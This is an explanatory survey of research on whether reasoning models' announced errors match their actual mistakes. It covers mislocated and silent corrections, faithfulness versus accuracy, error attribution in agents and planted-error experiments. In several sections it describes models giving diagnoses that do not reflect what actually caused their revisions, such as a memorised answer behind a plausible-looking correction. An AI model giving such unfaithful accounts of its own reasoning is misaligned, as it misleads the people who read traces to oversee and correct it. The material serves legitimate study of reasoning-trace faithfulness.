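# Whether the errors that reasoning models announce are the errors they made

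## What a stated error diagnosis is and how it can miss

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended reasoning before it gives an answer. This written reasoning is its reasoning trace, which many researchers call a chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates how such a model differs from one without reasoning, using a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. The model without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then interprets every line of the riddle to fit that answer. The reasoning model first goes through the lines, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them, and then answers.

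Both kinds of model produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position t, the model uses all the preceding text to compute a probability p(v_t | v_1, …, v_{t−1}) for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it and repeats. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning models as having gone through a further stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The paper notes that the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, not on whether the trace is valid. Many of these models put special markers around the trace to separate it from the answer. To study a trace, researchers divide it into steps. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), for instance, counts each sentence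 as one step.

Reasoning traces often contain remarks about the reasoning itself. The best-known example comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At an intermediate stage of training, it interrupted a solution with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" (quoted in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that in the model's successor, DeepSeek-R1, "wait" and "alternatively" often mark where the model reconsiders what it has written.

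A stated diagnosis is a claim in a reasoning trace about a mistake in the trace's own earlier steps (that there is one, where it is, what it is). An example is "Wait, I made a mistake in step 3." This claim is true or false, but it is also new input that makes a fresh attempt at step 3 more likely. A false diagnosis can still lead to a useful recalculation, because this effect doesn't depend on the claim being true.

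One small problem will serve throughout. Five crates hold 16 apples each. Twelve of the apples are bad, and a packer puts the rest into bags of 4. How many bags does the packer fill? The answer is 17, since 5 × 16 = 80, 80 − 12 = 68 and 68 / 4 = 17. Suppose that a model writes this instead:

> Step 1: 5 × 16 = 90.
> Step 2: 90 − 12 = 78.
> Step 3: 78 / 4 = 19.5.

The packer can't fill half a bag, and the model's next word is "Wait". Steps 2 and 3 contain wrong numbers, but each follows correctly from the line above it. Only step 1 is a mistake in its own right. (It is both the first error and the decisive error, two notions that can come apart in longer traces.)

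### The five parts of a self-correction

A complete correction of this trace might run as follows:

> Wait, half a bag is impossible. I made a mistake in step 1: 5 × 16 is 80, not 90. So 80 − 12 = 68, and 68 / 4 = 17. The packer fills 17 bags.

The correction has five parts. The model first raises an alarm, which states only that something has gone wrong. It then names the place (step 1) and gives an account of the mistake (a wrong product). After this diagnosis, it makes the change, here a new product carried through the later steps, and gives the final answer. All five parts are correct in this continuation, so the diagnosis is accurate and the repair follows from it.

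Researchers usually divide self-correction into fewer parts. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, separates detecting that a solution contains an error, locating the first error, and producing a corrected solution. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, use much the same three parts, which they call verification, localization and correction. These divisions suit experiments that ask a model to review a finished solution, but they are a little coarse for remarks that appear unprompted in the middle of a trace. Li counts a correction as successful when the new answer matches the known one, so the change is not assessed separately from the answer. Locating an error also doesn't show what the model takes the error to be, so the location and the model's account of the error need separate checks.

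The system that Samanta and colleagues built also removes the faulty line. Software cuts the solution off just before the step that the model has named, and the model continues from there. In an ordinary trace, an error such as "5 × 16 = 90" stays where it was and the correction comes after it, so the model has both in its input for the rest of the solution.

The words that usually signal an error are poor evidence of one on their own. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates uses of "wait" that reopen the reasoning from uses that merely introduce a recheck, as in "Wait, but let me double-check", which asserts no error. Some of the vocabulary may also be imitation. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on a very large model trained by reinforcement learning, describes the model signalling errors with phrases like "brain fart" and suggests that it picked these up from internet forums in its training text. *Inherited,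 Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces the word "wait" mostly to training data. A model could therefore acquire the habit of announcing errors separately from any ability to find them, though none of this shows that the words are meaningless when a model uses them.

Alarms also differ in what prompts them. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) separates corrections that follow a clear sign of trouble, such as a result that violates a stated condition, from those that start from mere suspicion. The half bag is a clear sign, but it appeared by luck. If step 1 had contained the slightly larger error 5 × 16 = 92, the trace would have gone on to 80 apples and 20 full bags. Nothing on the page would have looked odd, and the alarm might never have come.

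### How a diagnosis can miss

The half bag shows up in step 3, while the mistake is in step 1. That gap makes it easy to name the wrong step:

> Wait, half a bag is impossible. I made a mistake in step 2, in the subtraction. 80 − 12 = 68, and 68 / 4 = 17. The packer fills 17 bags.

This is a mislocated correction, in which a real error prompted the repair but the repair is attributed to the wrong step. The subtraction in step 2 was correct, since 90 − 12 is 78. The continuation replaces 90 with 80 without mentioning the change. A reader who checks only the answer won't notice the problem, and a training process that rewards only the answer gives this continuation the same reward as the accurate one.

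In longer traces, the first visible symptom can be much further from the error. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a mathematics student using a visual tool to find the error in a 97-step trace. Early on, the model had made a mistake in borrowing from the thousands digit. This led to impossible values later, such as a digit equal to 10, and the model repeatedly made local repairs around them. The student had to work backwards through the steps to find the borrowing mistake.

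A diagnosis can also name the right step and describe the wrong mistake:

> Wait, I made a mistake in step 1: I counted six crates instead of five. 5 × 16 = 80, so 80 − 12 = 68, and 68 / 4 = 17.

Six crates would have given 96, and step 1 already contains a 5. The diagnosis identifies the right step and the repair works, but the model did not make the stated mistake. A test that scores only the step number would mark this diagnosis correct.

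Sometimes the diagnosis is fine and the change has nothing to do with it:

> Wait, I made a mistake in step 1: 5 × 16 is 80, not 90. Bags have to be whole, so I round 19.5 down to 19. The packer fills 19 bags.

An unrelated change can also produce the correct answer. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) includes continuations by partly trained language models (not reasoning models) that were given a faulty solution followed by the word "Wait,". In one problem, a litre spills from a mixture of two drinks, and the task is to find how much water is left. The faulty solution subtracted the whole litre as if it were pure water and got 14.67 litres. The model's stated objection was that 14.67 is not a whole number, and it rounded the figure up to 15, which happens to be correct. The mistake about the spilled litre remained, but scoring based on final answers would count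 this as a success.

A claimed error may also lead nowhere at all:

> Wait, I made a mistake in step 3. Let me redo it: 78 / 4 = 19.5. The packer fills 19.5 bags.

A model can be right that it has made an error but look for it in the wrong place and repeat its earlier calculation. The Essential AI examples include a similar case, a salary problem in which the model questions a percentage, recalculates it and gets the same wrong figure. In another example, a list of vegetables had counted three cabbages as one, which gave a total of 10 instead of 12. The continuation reads "I forgot the onion! That makes 11 vegetables." The list had already included the onion. The model was right that the total was wrong, but the mistake it described had not happened, and its correction brought the total closer to 12 without reaching it.

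The opposite case is a silent correction, in which the model recovers from an error that the trace never mentions:

> The 68 good apples fill 17 bags.

A model can correct an error without flagging it, locating it or explaining it, as when the figure 78 becomes 68 from one line to the next. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a triangle whose hypotenuse the model calculates as 16 but later adds in as 13, the correct length, without comment. It is hard to tell from the text whether the model processed the wrong line and rejected it or never used that line. The same ambiguity arises in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), where some solutions compute past a false step. Human annotators classed these solutions as bypassing the step because the text gave no evidence of engaging with it.

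All of these start from a faulty trace. A false alarm starts from a sound one. Suppose the model has correctly written 5 × 16 = 80, 80 − 12 = 68 and 68 / 4 = 17, and then continues:

> Wait, I forgot to take out the bad apples. 68 − 12 = 56, and 56 / 4 = 14. The packer fills 14 bags.

Step 2 had already removed them. This false alarm turns a correct answer into a wrong one, though a milder one could lead to a recheck that leaves 17 unchanged.

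### Accuracy and faithfulness

Every check so far has compared the diagnosis with the earlier steps. This shows whether the diagnosis is accurate, meaning that those steps contain the stated mistake. In mathematics, the comparison requires some arithmetic but no knowledge of the model. It doesn't show whether the diagnosis is faithful, meaning that the stated mistake is what led the model to revise.

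The general notion of faithfulness is older than reasoning models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. This differs from the accuracy of a diagnosis, which is how well the diagnosis matches the written steps. They separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argue that human judgement can't measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject correct answers supplied by people as a standard, since these reflect what the model should have done. In the apple problem, an answer key shows that 5 × 16 = 90 is wrong but doesn't help explain why the model changed course.

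The two properties vary independently. In the table below the causes are stipulated, because the text alone wouldn't reveal them.

| | Faithful: the stated mistake led to the revision | Unfaithful: something else led to the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate: the earlier steps contain the stated mistake | "5 × 16 is 80, not 90." The model's internal processing had registered the wrong product, and that set off the rewrite. | "5 × 16 is 80, not 90." The model had met the same problem in training, and the memorised answer 17 set off the rewrite. The named step was supplied to fit. |
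| Inaccurate: the earlier steps do not contain the stated mistake | "I forgot to take out the bad apples", written after the sound trace. The model's processing had failed to register step 2, and that set off the second subtraction. | "I made a mistake in step 2, in the subtraction." The wrong product in step 1 had in fact set off the rewrite. |

The two cells in the upper row contain the same words, so telling them apart takes evidence from outside the sentence, such as the results of altering the trace or looking inside the model. In the lower left cell, the mistake never occurred, so it can't have caused the sentence. The cause was a faulty internal representation of the trace, in which the bad apples were still there, and the sentence reports that representation correctly.

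Real cases will often be less tidy than the table, because the half bag, a recomputed product and a memorised answer could all contribute to one revision. Barez and colleagues argue that language models tend to use several routes in parallel, so a single line of prose describes at best one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg had already concluded that probably no explanation can be strictly faithful, and proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. For a diagnosis, that means asking how much the revision depended on the stated mistake.

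The distinction matters most to people who read traces to find out what a model did. Suppose a developer reads many traces like the mislocated one, concludes that the model is weak at subtraction, and adds subtraction exercises to its training, which leaves the multiplication fault in place. Checking each diagnosis for accuracy would prevent this mistake but not a subtler one. The developer might see "5 × 16 is 80, not 90", confirm that it is correct, and infer that the model checks its products. If a memorised answer prompted the correction, the model may leave the same slip uncorrected in the next problem, where it has no answer to remember.

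This kind of reading is common. Barez and colleagues classified 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from April 2024 to June 2025 and found that about 22% based a method or a safety argument on treating the trace as a true account of the model's computation. They count diagnosing a model's errors from its trace as one such use. They also record the opposing view that a sound explanation has value even when the model reached its answer another way, much as a doctor can check a software diagnosis against textbook reasoning that the software never used. That seems right for someone who wants the apple problem solved, because an accurate diagnosis shows where the solution went wrong, however the model produced the diagnosis. But to predict how the model will handle the next problem, the diagnosis must also be faithful.

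## Deciding what actually went wrong

Grading a diagnosis takes an account of the failure that doesn't come from the diagnosis itself. If a model writes that it went wrong in step 4, someone else has to establish which step was wrong, and "wrong" can mean several things. Take a rectangle with sides 7 and 24, cut in two along its diagonal. The task is to find the perimeter of one of the triangles, which is 7 + 24 + 25 = 56. An invented trace runs as follows:

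> Step 1: 24² = 566.
> Step 2: 7² + 24² = 49 + 566 = 615.
> Step 3: The diagonal would be √615, about 24.8. That looks odd. 24² is really 576, so the sum is 625 and the diagonal is 25.
> Step 4: 7 + 24 + 25 = 54.

The model made an error in step 1, then flagged and corrected it in step 3. Its final answer was still wrong because of an addition in step 4 that it never flagged.

### First errors and decisive errors

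Write a trace as a question q followed by steps s_1, …, s_T. Let e_t = 1 if step s_t does not follow from q and the steps before it, and e_t = 0 if it does. The first error is then

F = min{t : e_t = 1}.

Here F = 1. The total in step 2, 615, is wrong, but it follows from 566. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, arrive at the same step by labelling prefixes (the trace up to a given point) instead of single steps. A prefix is labelled 1 once it contains an error, so the first error is the step at which the label changes from 0 to 1. They do this because every step after an error inherits it, so there is no clear answer to whether such a step is correct on its own.

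Even experts often disagree about where the first error in a solution is. *ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, in which human annotators marked the earliest wrong step or found none. Three annotators checked each solution, and more were added until three agreed. The first three agreed on 80–96% of sound solutions, depending on the problem set. For flawed solutions, they agreed on 67% for grade-school problems and only 48% for the hardest olympiad problems.

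The decisive error is defined by the outcome. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, formalised it for teams of agents, meaning language models that act step by step, for example by searching the web or running code. Let Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, leave everything before it untouched, and call the result τ^(t). The mistake is decisive if the new run succeeds. Several mistakes may qualify, in which case Zhang and colleagues take the earliest:

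D = min{t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(t)) = 0}.

In the rectangle trace, D = 4. Repairing the addition gives 56, whereas repairing step 1 only produces the correct square two steps sooner and leaves the addition as it was. This result depends on how a repair affects the later steps, and the original definition is a little loose on that point. Zhang and colleagues have the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which, read literally, would fix the addition as well and make the slip in step 1 decisive. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) avoids the problem by excluding any error that has been corrected by the end of the run. For judging diagnoses, the narrower reading is more useful, in which a repair changes the later steps that depend on it but leaves unrelated mistakes in place.

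On that reading, a trace can have a first error and no decisive one. If the addition in step 4 had been right, nothing would have failed, but step 1 would still be wrong. The labelling instructions in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) cover this case by having a judge model mark a step incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right. A trace with two unrelated, unrepaired mistakes also has no single decisive error, because fixing one leaves the other in place. *ReCast* (2026), which looks for the root cause of agent failures, labels every step except the earliest decisive one "non-root", so a step with that label may still contain an error.

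Neither definition picks out the step where the problem becomes visible, which is step 3 in the rectangle trace. *LongRCA Bench* explicitly rules out steps that only carry out, spread or expose an earlier error.

The text also doesn't show how the slip happened. A model might write 566 because it has stored the wrong square, or because it computed 576 and then produced the wrong digit. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, studied a similar ambiguity in models that choose an agent's next action from a list without writing any reasoning. Such a model may misread the situation, or read it correctly and still choose badly. Alongside each choice, they asked separate factual questions about the situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded. For the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of the wrong choices came in situations where the model answered every factual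 question correctly. This doesn't establish the cause of each error. As they point out, the questions can separate the two explanations only if the answers are enough to determine a correct action, and correct answers don't reveal the internal computation. Similarly, a reader can check a stated correction such as "24² is 576, not 566" against the trace, but can't check the explanation "I misremembered the square" in the same way.

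### Traces that take something back

Many methods for grading reasoning rest on a simple rule, which Jia and colleagues call the weakest link: a chain is correct if every step is correct, and incorrect if any step is wrong. If y is the label of a prefix, the rule implies

y(τ_{:t+1}) ≥ y(τ_{:t}),

so a prefix that has gone bad never becomes good again. The rule is convenient for training. It lets a grading model learn to find bad steps from final answers alone, because a wrong answer implies that some step was wrong.

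The rule fails when a model backtracks. After step 3 of the rectangle trace, the label stays at 1 because the wrong square is still in the trace, even though nothing the model uses later depends on it. If the addition in step 4 had been correct, the trace would have reached 56 by sound reasoning, and the rule would still have marked it as wrong.

Jia and colleagues set self-correction aside in their main analysis but sketch a way to handle it in an appendix. They represent the reasoning as a graph whose nodes are premises and conclusions, with arrows showing what the model derived from what. Ordinary steps add nodes, and retractions delete them. The grader judges only the active derivation, meaning what remains after the deletions. In the rectangle trace, the active derivation is faulty after steps 1 and 2, sound after step 3 and faulty again after step 4. Comparing successive states shows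 that step 3 helped and step 4 did harm. They did not test this conceptual proposal on traces with backtracking, and someone would still have to decide what the model has retracted. That is easy when the trace contains an explicit correction such as "24² is really 576", but hard when a number changes without comment.

*Beyond the First Error* (2025) gets a similar result with labels for individual steps. A step counts as incorrect if it builds on an earlier error, and as correct if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (Bao and Carpuat, 2026) separates errors that persist from errors fixed later in the trace, and drops the fixed ones from its analysis. This makes sense for finding out what damaged a translation, but it would remove many of the most interesting cases from a study of self-correction, because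 the model may have correctly diagnosed the errors it found and fixed.

A diagnosis made in the middle of a trace should be compared with the errors present at that point. The remark about 24² in step 3 is accurate, but a benchmark that stored only the decisive error would mark it wrong because it doesn't name a mistake the model had not yet made. When a model reviews its work after giving a final answer, it is fairer to compare its diagnosis with the decisive error.

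### One failure, several explanations

Researchers have studied how to assign blame for errors most closely in agents, whose failed runs can exceed a hundred steps. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Each expert was unsure about 15–30% of the labels before the group discussed them. The experts worked from logs, so each label is a judgement about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

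In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of these cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of the 14, the agents had made several fresh attempts within one run, and each attempt could contain its own decisive error. In seven, they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so a poor location score may be due as much to the labels as to the model. Long reasoning traces are probably hard to label for the same reason, since they also often abandon one approach and start another.

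*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single correct label often doesn't exist. Three experts independently marked every step that they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, and only one expert marked 56.1%. The paper attributes the disagreement to different ideas of how the run should have gone. One analyst may expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The figures alone don't prove this, because experts also overlook things and differ in how readily they call a step a cause. The reruns by Ma and colleagues are stronger evidence, because several distinct interventions could each repair the same failed task.

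Errors are less ambiguous in mathematics, since the value of 24² doesn't depend on anyone's strategy, but it can still be unclear which step is wrong. If step 1 defines x as a daughter's age and step 2 uses x as her mother's age, rewriting either step gives a consistent solution. The first-error rule takes earlier steps as given, so it places the error in step 2.

In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, a study of a financial research agent, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) found that language models agreed more often about what had gone wrong in a failed run than about where. An automatic analyser diagnosed 20 failed runs, and four other language models read the same runs without seeing its diagnoses. A further model judged whether pairs of explanations described the same fault. The analyser and a reader agreed on the fault in 75 of 80 comparisons, and pairs of readers agreed in 112 of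 120. The analyser and a reader placed the decisive event within five events of each other in 45 of 80 comparisons, and pairs of readers did so in 84 of 120.

The third question was which layer of the system was responsible for the failure: the agent's instructions, its tools, its data or the model itself. The readers chose the model in 66 of 80 labels, whereas the researchers' scheme assigned 13 of the 20 failures to the instructions. Galeone and colleagues attribute this to the readers identifying which layer had made the error, while the scheme recorded which layer had to change to fix the problem. Both answers can be right, so a benchmark's designers have to specify which question they are asking before they can mark either answer wrong.

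Agreement among language models is weak evidence because they may miss the same errors. In one run, the analyser predicted that correcting one decision would reverse the result of every later check that depended on it. In another run of the same task, the model had made the recommended decision and still failed all eight checks.

That comparison was a lucky accident, but experimenters can also create it deliberately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They want researchers to restore the run to an earlier point, change only the suspected item and let the agent continue. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turn this procedure into a score. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement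 action a′ at step t. The original agent then continues k = 5 times from there, and another five times from its own original action a_t. With Y = 1 for a continuation that succeeds, the score is

ρ = (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a_t).

If the agent succeeded in four of five runs after the replacement and one of five after the original action, the difference would be 80% − 20%, or 60 percentage points. The subtraction removes the successes the agent would have had anyway on a second try. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also resamples a step and measures how far the outcomes shift, which makes decisiveness a matter of degree.

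Any repair that works can count in replay, so the method works well for failures with several valid explanations. It is somewhat less precise, because an effective repair need not be at the earliest cause, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. Some failures also have no wrong step to find. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, could confirm a decisive step by replay in only 66 of 596 failed runs, mostly because the agent had stopped before finishing the job.

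Restoring an agent's environment exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that seemingly identical copies of a software environment diverged from the original run in 20 of 24 cases at the higher of two error rates for the agent's tools. The copies diverged because they had not saved the position of the random-number generator. A reasoning trace is easier to replay because its state is little more than the text so far.

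### Scoring a diagnosis

Once a reference exists, researchers can compare a model's diagnoses with it in several ways. In an invented example, a study collects 200 ten-step traces, half of which contain an error. The model reports an error in 60 of the flawed traces and 20 of the sound ones, and it identifies the right step in 30 of the flawed traces. It revises something after 64 of its 80 reports, and in 48 of those cases it changes the item it had identified as wrong. Its final answer changes in 40 cases.

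| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are true | 60 / 80 | 75% |
| Share of errors announced | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Location accuracy given a true alarm | 30 / 60 | 50% |
| Match between claim and change | 48 / 64 | 75% |
| Rate of changed answers | 40 / 80 | 50% |

The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how many of the traces are flawed. Suppose the same model writes 1,000 traces, of which only 100 are flawed. At the same rates, it raises 60 true alarms and 180 false ones, so the share falls from 75% to 25%. The share of errors announced stays at 60%, but that measure counts an error as missed even when the model silently corrects it.

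Benchmarks often combine detection and location in one score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) defines the usual score, F1, as the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions (naming the first error) and accuracy on sound solutions (finding nothing wrong). In the invented study, these accuracies are 30% and 80%, which gives 2 × 0.3 × 0.8 / 1.1, or about 44%. The harmonic mean penalises a model that always or never reports an error. Jia and colleagues list one model that passed every sound grade-school solution but found the first error in only 15.5% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 26.8%. But F1 doesn't show whether a model failed to detect an error or failed to locate it. In the invented study, the model fails on 70 of the flawed traces, 40 because it reported no error and 30 because it reported one but didn't name the right step.

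The location score of 50%, or 30 of the 60 traces, is well above the 10%, or 6 traces, expected from picking one of ten steps at random. This comparison matters because models sometimes do worse than random guessing. In the shorter runs that Zhang and colleagues collected, GPT-4o named the labelled step about 13% of the time when it read the whole log at once, against 19% for random guessing.

Uniform guessing may still be too weak a baseline. If a model announces an error right after step 5, the error can only be in one of five steps, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. Errors also tend to cluster. In the agent failures that Naagarajan and Streif examined, always naming the last step was right 67–96% of the time. They recommend testing the rules "always first", "always middle" and "always last", choosing the best on half of the runs, and reporting how far a method beats it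 on the other half. If 24 of the 60 errors in the invented study were in step 1, "always first" would score 40%, and the model's lead would shrink from 40 points to 10.

Every mistake in the reference also affects the location score. Judge models often supply the reference, as with the consensus judge that Samanta and colleagues use. Bao and Carpuat kept only errors that their judge flagged in at least three of five attempts, then asked bilingual annotators to check a sample. The annotators confirmed 93.1% of the flagged errors in translations into Urdu but only 50.0% in translations into Spanish.

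Checking whether a model's change matches the error it announced requires no reference, because the check compares the diagnosis only with what the model did next. A model can therefore score well by blaming a correct step and then rewriting it. A match also doesn't show that the diagnosis is faithful.

To tell whether an alarm was followed by a changed answer, experimenters need the model's answer from before the alarm. Either the trace has already stated one, or they cut the trace at the alarm and make the model answer immediately. The direction of the change also matters. Suppose 28 of the 40 changes turn a wrong answer into a right one, 7 do the opposite, and 5 replace one wrong answer with another. The alarms then come with a net gain of 21 correct answers. If the model blamed the wrong step in 10 of the 28 successful cases, scoring only answers would count those 10 as successful self-corrections,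 while scoring only locations would count them as failures.

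## Experiments that plant an error at a known place

Labelling a natural failure takes judgement, and experts often disagree about the result. Experimenters can avoid most of this work by making the mistake themselves. They take a trace in which every step is right, change one value, delete whatever came after it, and have the model continue as though it had written the altered text. In the crate problem, they would change 5 × 16 = 80 to 5 × 16 = 90 and cut everything after it. They then know exactly where the first error is. (Researchers also alter steps to measure how much an answer depends on them, which is a separate question.)

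The model can now name the error ("5 × 16 is 80, not 90"), recover silently by writing 80 − 12 = 68 on the next line, or carry on with 90 − 12 = 78. The choice of score matters because silent recovery was the most common outcome in some of these experiments.

### Altered numbers in word problems

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, ran an early version of the experiment on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, none of which is a reasoning model. They collected 300 correct solutions from each model on each of four sets of school word problems, changed a number in each solution, usually by 1 to 3, and let the model finish. They discarded cases where the changed number made no difference to the answer, so a correct answer meant the model had recovered from the error. Three students sorted the recoveries by hand, because the researchers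 couldn't get a language model to do it accurately.

The paper calls recoveries "faithful" or "unfaithful", and its main text describes a faithful recovery as one in which the model explicitly identifies its error. The appendix gives a looser rule that also counts silent corrections, in which the model redoes the calculation without comment or states the correct value right after the wrong one. Explicit comments didn't have to be specific, and "I'm sorry, that's not correct" was enough. In an unfaithful recovery, the right number reappears after incoherent text or with nothing in the text to account for it. "Visible" and "unexplained" are better names for the two groups, because the results show whether the text contains some sign of the recovery but provide little evidence of whether the model named the right error.

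Yee and colleagues first varied the size of the error by adding either 1 or 101 to the same number. All three models recovered more often from the larger error, which is easier to notice. On GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math problems, GPT-4 recovered from the small error in 79% of cases and from the large one in 98%, and its recovery was visible in 51% and 81% of cases. Claude 3 Opus recovered in 68% and 90% of cases, but almost never visibly (2.7% for the small error and 1.8% for the large one).

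They then replaced ten characters in the text before the error, leaving the numbers alone, to make that text look unreliable. GPT-4's visible recoveries on GSM8K rose from 52% to 69%. Claude's overall recovery rate rose from 70% to 99%, while its visible recoveries fell from 3.2% to 1.4%. Telling Claude to notice and fix any mistakes raised its overall recovery rate only to 77%, but raised its visible recoveries to 16%.

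The position of the error mattered most. In this experiment, which used only GPT-4, the model recovered in 95% of GSM8K cases when the altered number had already appeared correctly earlier in the text, 79% when the number was a newly calculated result, and only 26% when the wrong result appeared twice. In one of the paper's examples, the model recovered only partially. Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The altered solution twice gives Samantha $123 instead of $125. In the final sum, the model uses the correct $125 for Samantha without comment but keeps Daisy's $173, which came from the wrong figure, so it gets $398 instead of $400.

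Visible and unexplained recoveries didn't always rise and fall together. On the SVAMP problem set, repeating the wrong result cut GPT-4's visible recoveries from 55% to 14% but raised its unexplained ones from 21% to 41%. Yee and colleagues infer that the two kinds of recovery have distinct mechanisms. They overstate the pattern when they say that whatever raises one lowers the other, because the larger error raised both in Llama 3. A single process of recomputation might produce much the same pattern if models varied in when they commented on it.

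### Whose mistake it appears to be

A model may leave a planted error alone because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it doesn't use what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error in either the model's own reply or the user's message. In the simplest example, the user asks for 1 + 1. The model finished without a correction when its own reply already began "The answer is 3," but corrected the sum when the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer.

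Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the self-correction blind spot:

B = 1 − P_own / P_user,

where each P is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right final answer. If a model did so in 80% of cases when the error was the user's and in 28% when the error was its own, B would be 1 − 0.28 / 0.80, or 65%. The average for 14 non-reasoning models was 64.5%.

Appending the word "Wait" to the model's own error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 12% to 87% with reasoning mode off, slightly above the 84% the model achieved with reasoning on. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with their own errors than with the user's. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Words such as "wait" and "however" are rare in the example answers used to train ordinary chat models, but the typical example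 contains 30 of them in one collection of text from reasoning models and 170 in another. Training one small model on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

These results concern final answers, so they don't show whether any model named the planted error. The two versions also differ in more than the apparent author. An error in the user's message calls for a reply, but a model can stop after an error at the end of its own answer. Tsui acknowledges that the role and the turn change together. "Wait" may help partly because a response can't easily end there. Every solution in the benchmark is wrong, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to make a correct one wrong.

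In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the role more directly and scored whether the model named the error rather than whether its answer was correct. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, as a new block in the model's reasoning. After letting the model run for two turns, they kept only the problems where it had not corrected the claim. They then told the model to audit its reasoning and to identify and correct any result that looked wrong.

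The baseline condition added only that instruction. The other conditions placed an exact copy of the wrong claim before it, in a user message (with or without "Wait,"), as calculator output, or in a system message tagged as memory. A system message normally carries background information or instructions from whoever set up the model. A judge model marked the attempt as a success only if the tested model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

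The experiment covered nine models and 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. The table gives eight of the combinations.

| Model and task | Named the error in the baseline | Largest significant gain, in points | Where the copy appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 86.7 | Memory |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 93.3 | User message |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | 53.3 | Memory |
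| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0% | 50.0 | User message |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | 40.0 | User message or memory |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, arithmetic | 66.7% | 23.3 | Memory |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, arithmetic | 53.3% | 30.0 | Memory |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning model), arithmetic | 76.7% | None | |

Ten of the 12 combinations showed a significant gain in at least one condition, and nine still did after correcting for the number of comparisons. The samples are small. Qwen2.5-72B's 16.7% is five problems out of 30, which is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 34%. The largest gains are far too big to be noise, but the data aren't sufficient to determine which role works best.

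Chen and colleagues also rescored two of the models on their final answers. In the baseline condition, Llama-3.3-70B never named the wrong claim but reached the right answer in 70% of cases, while Qwen2.5-72B named the claim in 17% and answered correctly in 77%. With the copy in memory, Llama named the claim in 87% of cases but answered correctly in 57%. With the copy in the calculator's output, Llama named the claim in 3% and answered correctly in 87%. None of the changes in final answers was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that naming an error does harm, but it does show that how often a model names an error is a poor guide to how often it answers correctly despite one.

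To test whether repeating a claim simply draws attention to it, Chen and colleagues placed the copy inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning. The naming rate rose only from 17% to 23%, compared with 70% when the copy was labeled as memory. The role doesn't fully explain this difference, since neutral tags with no role raised the rate to 40%, while a system message with a nonsense tag raised it to only 30%. For this model, much of the increase seems to come from the word "memory". When the prompt warned more generally that previous thoughts might contain errors, the rate fell to 3%.

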